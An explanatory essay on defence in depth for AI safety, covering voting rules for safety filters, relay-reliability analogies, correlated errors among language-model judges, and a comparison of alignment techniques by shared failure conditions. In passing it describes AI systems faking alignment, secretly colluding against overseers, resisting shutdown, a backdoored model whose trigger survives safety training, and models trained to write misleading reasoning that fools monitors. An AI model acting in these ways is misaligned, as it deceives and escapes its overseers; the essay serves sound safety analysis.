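If any layer can block an output, the system lets through a hundredth as much harm as a single layer would, but it also blocks almost three times as many good outputs. Ten such layers would block 18% of good outputs. Requiring two layers to object makes both kinds of mistake less common than they are with a single layer.

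The best rule depends on how common harmful outputs are and how much worse it is to miss one than to block a good one. Suppose 1,000 of every million outputs are harmful. Letting any layer block an output stops 27 more harmful outputs than requiring two objections, but it also blocks about 57,600 more good ones. It is the better rule only if missing a harmful output is at least 2,100 times as bad as blocking a good one. That ratio seems reasonable for instructions to build a biological weapon, but not for a rude joke, so a developer might want different rules for different hazards. If harmful outputs were ten times as common, the threshold would fall to about 210.

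### Relays that fail open or closed

Electrical engineers faced the same trade-off with relays, which are switches controlled by an electrical signal. A relay can fail open, so that no current flows when it should, or fail closed, so that current flows when it shouldn't. Two relays in series carry current only when both are closed, so one stuck closed does no harm. Two relays in parallel carry current when either is closed, so one stuck open does no harm. Each arrangement protects against one kind of failure but makes the other more likely.

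A US Air Force thesis by Stephenson (1963) recommends putting relays in series if they are more likely to fail closed, and in parallel if they are more likely to fail open. In one example, each relay fails closed 10% of the time and open 0.04% of the time, so it works 89.96% of the time. Four in series work 99.83% of the time, but the row is more likely to fail open than a single relay. Adding a second such row in parallel protects against these rare failures and raises the figure to 99.98%.

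Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however unreliable each relay is. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes their method as replacing one relay with a network of relays that all receive the same signal. Each relay must respond to the signal at least slightly, and the relays must fail independently.

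The same idea works for safety layers. A system can arrange four of the layers above in two pairs and block an output only if at least one layer in each pair flags it. It then misses 2.0% of harmful outputs and blocks 0.16% of good ones, both lower rates than a single layer's. Replacing each of the four layers with another such group of four gives sixteen layers, which together miss 0.08% of harmful outputs and block 0.001% of good ones.

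Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues report in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that Moore and Shannon's method tolerates much worse components than von Neumann's did and needs 100 to 1,000 times less redundancy. Moore and Shannon's method needs no separate voter, since the wiring determines whether current flows. A safety stack that requires two objections does need something to count them, but simple code can do this.

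Engineers also use 2-of-3 voting in industrial safety equipment because, as the handbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains, it tolerates one failure of either kind. For example, if one of three AI filters voting this way breaks and approves everything, the other two must both object before the system blocks an output. If it breaks and objects to everything, one more objection from either of the others is enough to block. The service keeps working in both cases, though with less protection against one kind of mistake. If any layer could block on its own, a filter that objected to everything would shut down the service.

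### When layers make the same mistakes

Economists have asked the same question about organisations, where a project might need every manager's approval or only one's. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* covers the arrangements between these extremes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) added correlated errors to this analysis and tested it with 28 language models. The models cast 174,384 votes on whether evidence supported a claim, a solution to a mathematics problem was right, a program worked, or an answer was true.

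Li and Hai measured correlation between hidden scores, as in the copula models that Chen tested. The correlation between models from different families averaged about 0.6, both on cases they should have approved and on cases they should have rejected. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among three of them barely improved decisions. Three safety filters that use the same model and prompt are therefore likely to act almost like one filter.

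To see how much a correlation of 0.6 matters, suppose the three layers' hidden scores are correlated to that degree on both harmful and good outputs. Each layer by itself still misses 10% of harmful outputs and blocks 2% of good ones:

| Rule | Harm missed, if independent | Harm missed, if correlated | Good blocked, if independent | Good blocked, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.1% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
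| Two must object | 2.8% | 7.3% | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| All must object | 27.1% | 20.5% | 0.0008% | 0.2% |

When any layer can block an output, correlated layers miss 22 times as much harm as independent layers would. They also block fewer good outputs, because their mistaken blocks often overlap. Like a shared cause of failure, correlation makes backups less reliable but helps a chain in which every component must work.

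A developer can detect this overlap by testing each layer on what the earlier layers missed. In this example, the second layer misses 10% of all harmful outputs but 39% of those that the first layer missed. The third misses 56% of those that got past the first two. Testing each layer separately on ordinary harmful outputs would give a 10% miss rate for all three.

Correlation also changes which rule is best. If 1,000 of every million outputs are harmful, these are the best rules for different costs of missing a harmful output, measured in wrongly blocked good ones:

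| Best rule | If independent | If correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All must object | Less than 5 | Less than 61 |
| Two must object | 5 to 2,100 | 61 to 740 |
| Any one can block | More than 2,100 | More than 740 |

When the layers' errors are correlated, a second objection provides less new information, so requiring two objections is the best rule over a much narrower range of trade-offs between missed harms and blocked good outputs. A developer who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would require two objections whether a missed harm was 1,000 times or 20 times as bad as a blocked good output. Letting any one layer block would be better at 1,000, and requiring three objections would be better at 20.

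Adding more correlated layers has limited value under majority voting. If a layer makes the right decision with probability p, which is above one half, and the correlation between hidden scores is ρ, then the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of layers grows. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of the layers above would still miss 4.9% of harmful outputs and block 0.4% of good ones. Real layers may do worse, because this model leaves out inputs that defeat every layer.

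Li and Hai tested whether measuring these correlations leads to better rules in practice. They used half the tasks to estimate each model's error rates and correlations and to choose a threshold for each group of models. They then scored the mistakes on the other half, using several ratios between the penalties for the two kinds of mistake. On their scale, the average penalty was 60.25 with a majority vote, 52.50 with the best threshold under independence, and 50.77 when they also used the correlations. The correlations changed the choice of threshold in 41% of cases, but more than four fifths of the total reduction came from accounting for error rates and penalties. A developer should therefore first decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

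The tasks came from four standard tests of facts, mathematics and code, so correlations between real safety filters could be quite different. Filters also vary more in design than language models that all answer the same prompt.

A split vote to approve an output can be stronger evidence that it is safe than a unanimous one. Suppose three reviewers each approve 80% of good outputs and 30% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent on good outputs but identical on harmful ones. Approval is then unanimous for 51% of good outputs and 30% of harmful ones, while exactly two reviewers approve 38% of good outputs and no harmful ones. A two-to-one vote for approval therefore proves that the output is good, while unanimous approval leaves considerable doubt. This is an extreme case, but Li and Hai show that a weaker version can occur whenever errors are more correlated on bad cases than on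 good ones.

### Seven alignment techniques

Developers also hope to combine different ways of making the model itself safe, but combining them will help less if they fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment (getting an AI system to behave as people intend) and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

The conditions are that:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or lost performance
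- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares people's goals
- AI systems secretly cooperate against the people overseeing them
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- a model applies its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways

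The last two columns count the conditions in Dung and Mai's summary table:

| Technique | How it works | Can fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People judge answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI judges answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
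| Debate | AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the combined work | 2 | 0 |

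RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap most, since all five conditions that can defeat RLHF can also defeat the other two. Dung and Mai attribute this to the three techniques' similar training process and shared reliance on judging work being easier than doing it. These techniques are also among the easiest to add to current models, so a developer who combines the easiest layers may gain little redundancy.

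Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, which is that safety training generalises dangerously. Dung and Mai therefore consider them a promising pair, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The condition they share affects every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both would probably reduce performance so much that companies would have little reason to use them.

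The researchers call their comparison highly exploratory. It rests largely on their reading of the literature and covers only a sample of techniques and conditions. Some of the judgements are inconsistent. For example, they write in the discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and to cooperation between AIs, but they mark it as safe from both in their table. If the discussion is right, the technique has four failure conditions instead of two.

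The counts also don't measure how likely each condition is. One shared weakness that is very likely to matter could be worse than five that are less likely to. The counts include any condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail together. In the 1986 experiment with student programs, some programs with the same bug usually failed on different inputs.

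Experiments provide some evidence that safety layers can fail together. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour did not reliably remove the problem, even in combination. This shows that several training methods can miss the same fault, but not how often they would all miss a fault that arises by accident.

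A weaker technique can be a better addition than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose the current safeguard misses 10% of harmful outputs. Adding one that misses only 5%, all of which the current one also misses, would lower the total missed to 5%. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of the current one, would lower it to 2%. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing research on techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, for example in case models begin to resist being shut down.

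### The case for more layers

Dung and Mai still favour defence in depth because they doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times. But if a shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each technique's 10% failure rate, all ten will fail together about 1% of the time, as often as the single technique.

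Overlap makes layers less useful, but they usually still help. In the correlated example, three layers that could each block an output together missed 2.2% of harmful outputs, while a single layer missed 10%. If any layer can block an output and the existing layers stay the same, adding another can't increase the share of harmful outputs that get through. The second condition may not hold, because people may check less carefully when they expect another layer to catch a problem, and AI teams have shown a similar effect.

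The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also supports layering, concluding that every current technical safeguard has flaws but that several together can offer much stronger protection. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection. One of its examples combines a model's safety training with input filters, output filters and other monitors. Developers increasingly use such combinations, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind uses it against misuse.

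It is harder to tell how well these combinations work. Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how effective safeguards are across real uses. In developers' published figures, attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions succeeded less often against newer models, but the success rate remained fairly high. These figures cover models released up to August 2025 and measure how well a model resists attack, not how often one layer stops an attack that another misses.

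Attackers can search for weaknesses that all the layers share, so these weaknesses can be more dangerous than tests on ordinary inputs suggest.

Training can also make separate layers fail together. Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if developers train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to write misleading reasoning. The monitor would then approve the model's mistakes. Keeping at least one monitor out of training would preserve a check that the model has not learned to satisfy.

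Layers outside the AI system may share fewer weaknesses with it. A person who obtains dangerous biological instructions still needs materials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists controls on laboratory supplies and screening of DNA orders as possible defences. A supplier's customer checks don't depend on a model's training, so an error that defeats every AI filter won't necessarily defeat them. But these checks protect only against harms that require those supplies, so defending against a cyberattack would take other layers.
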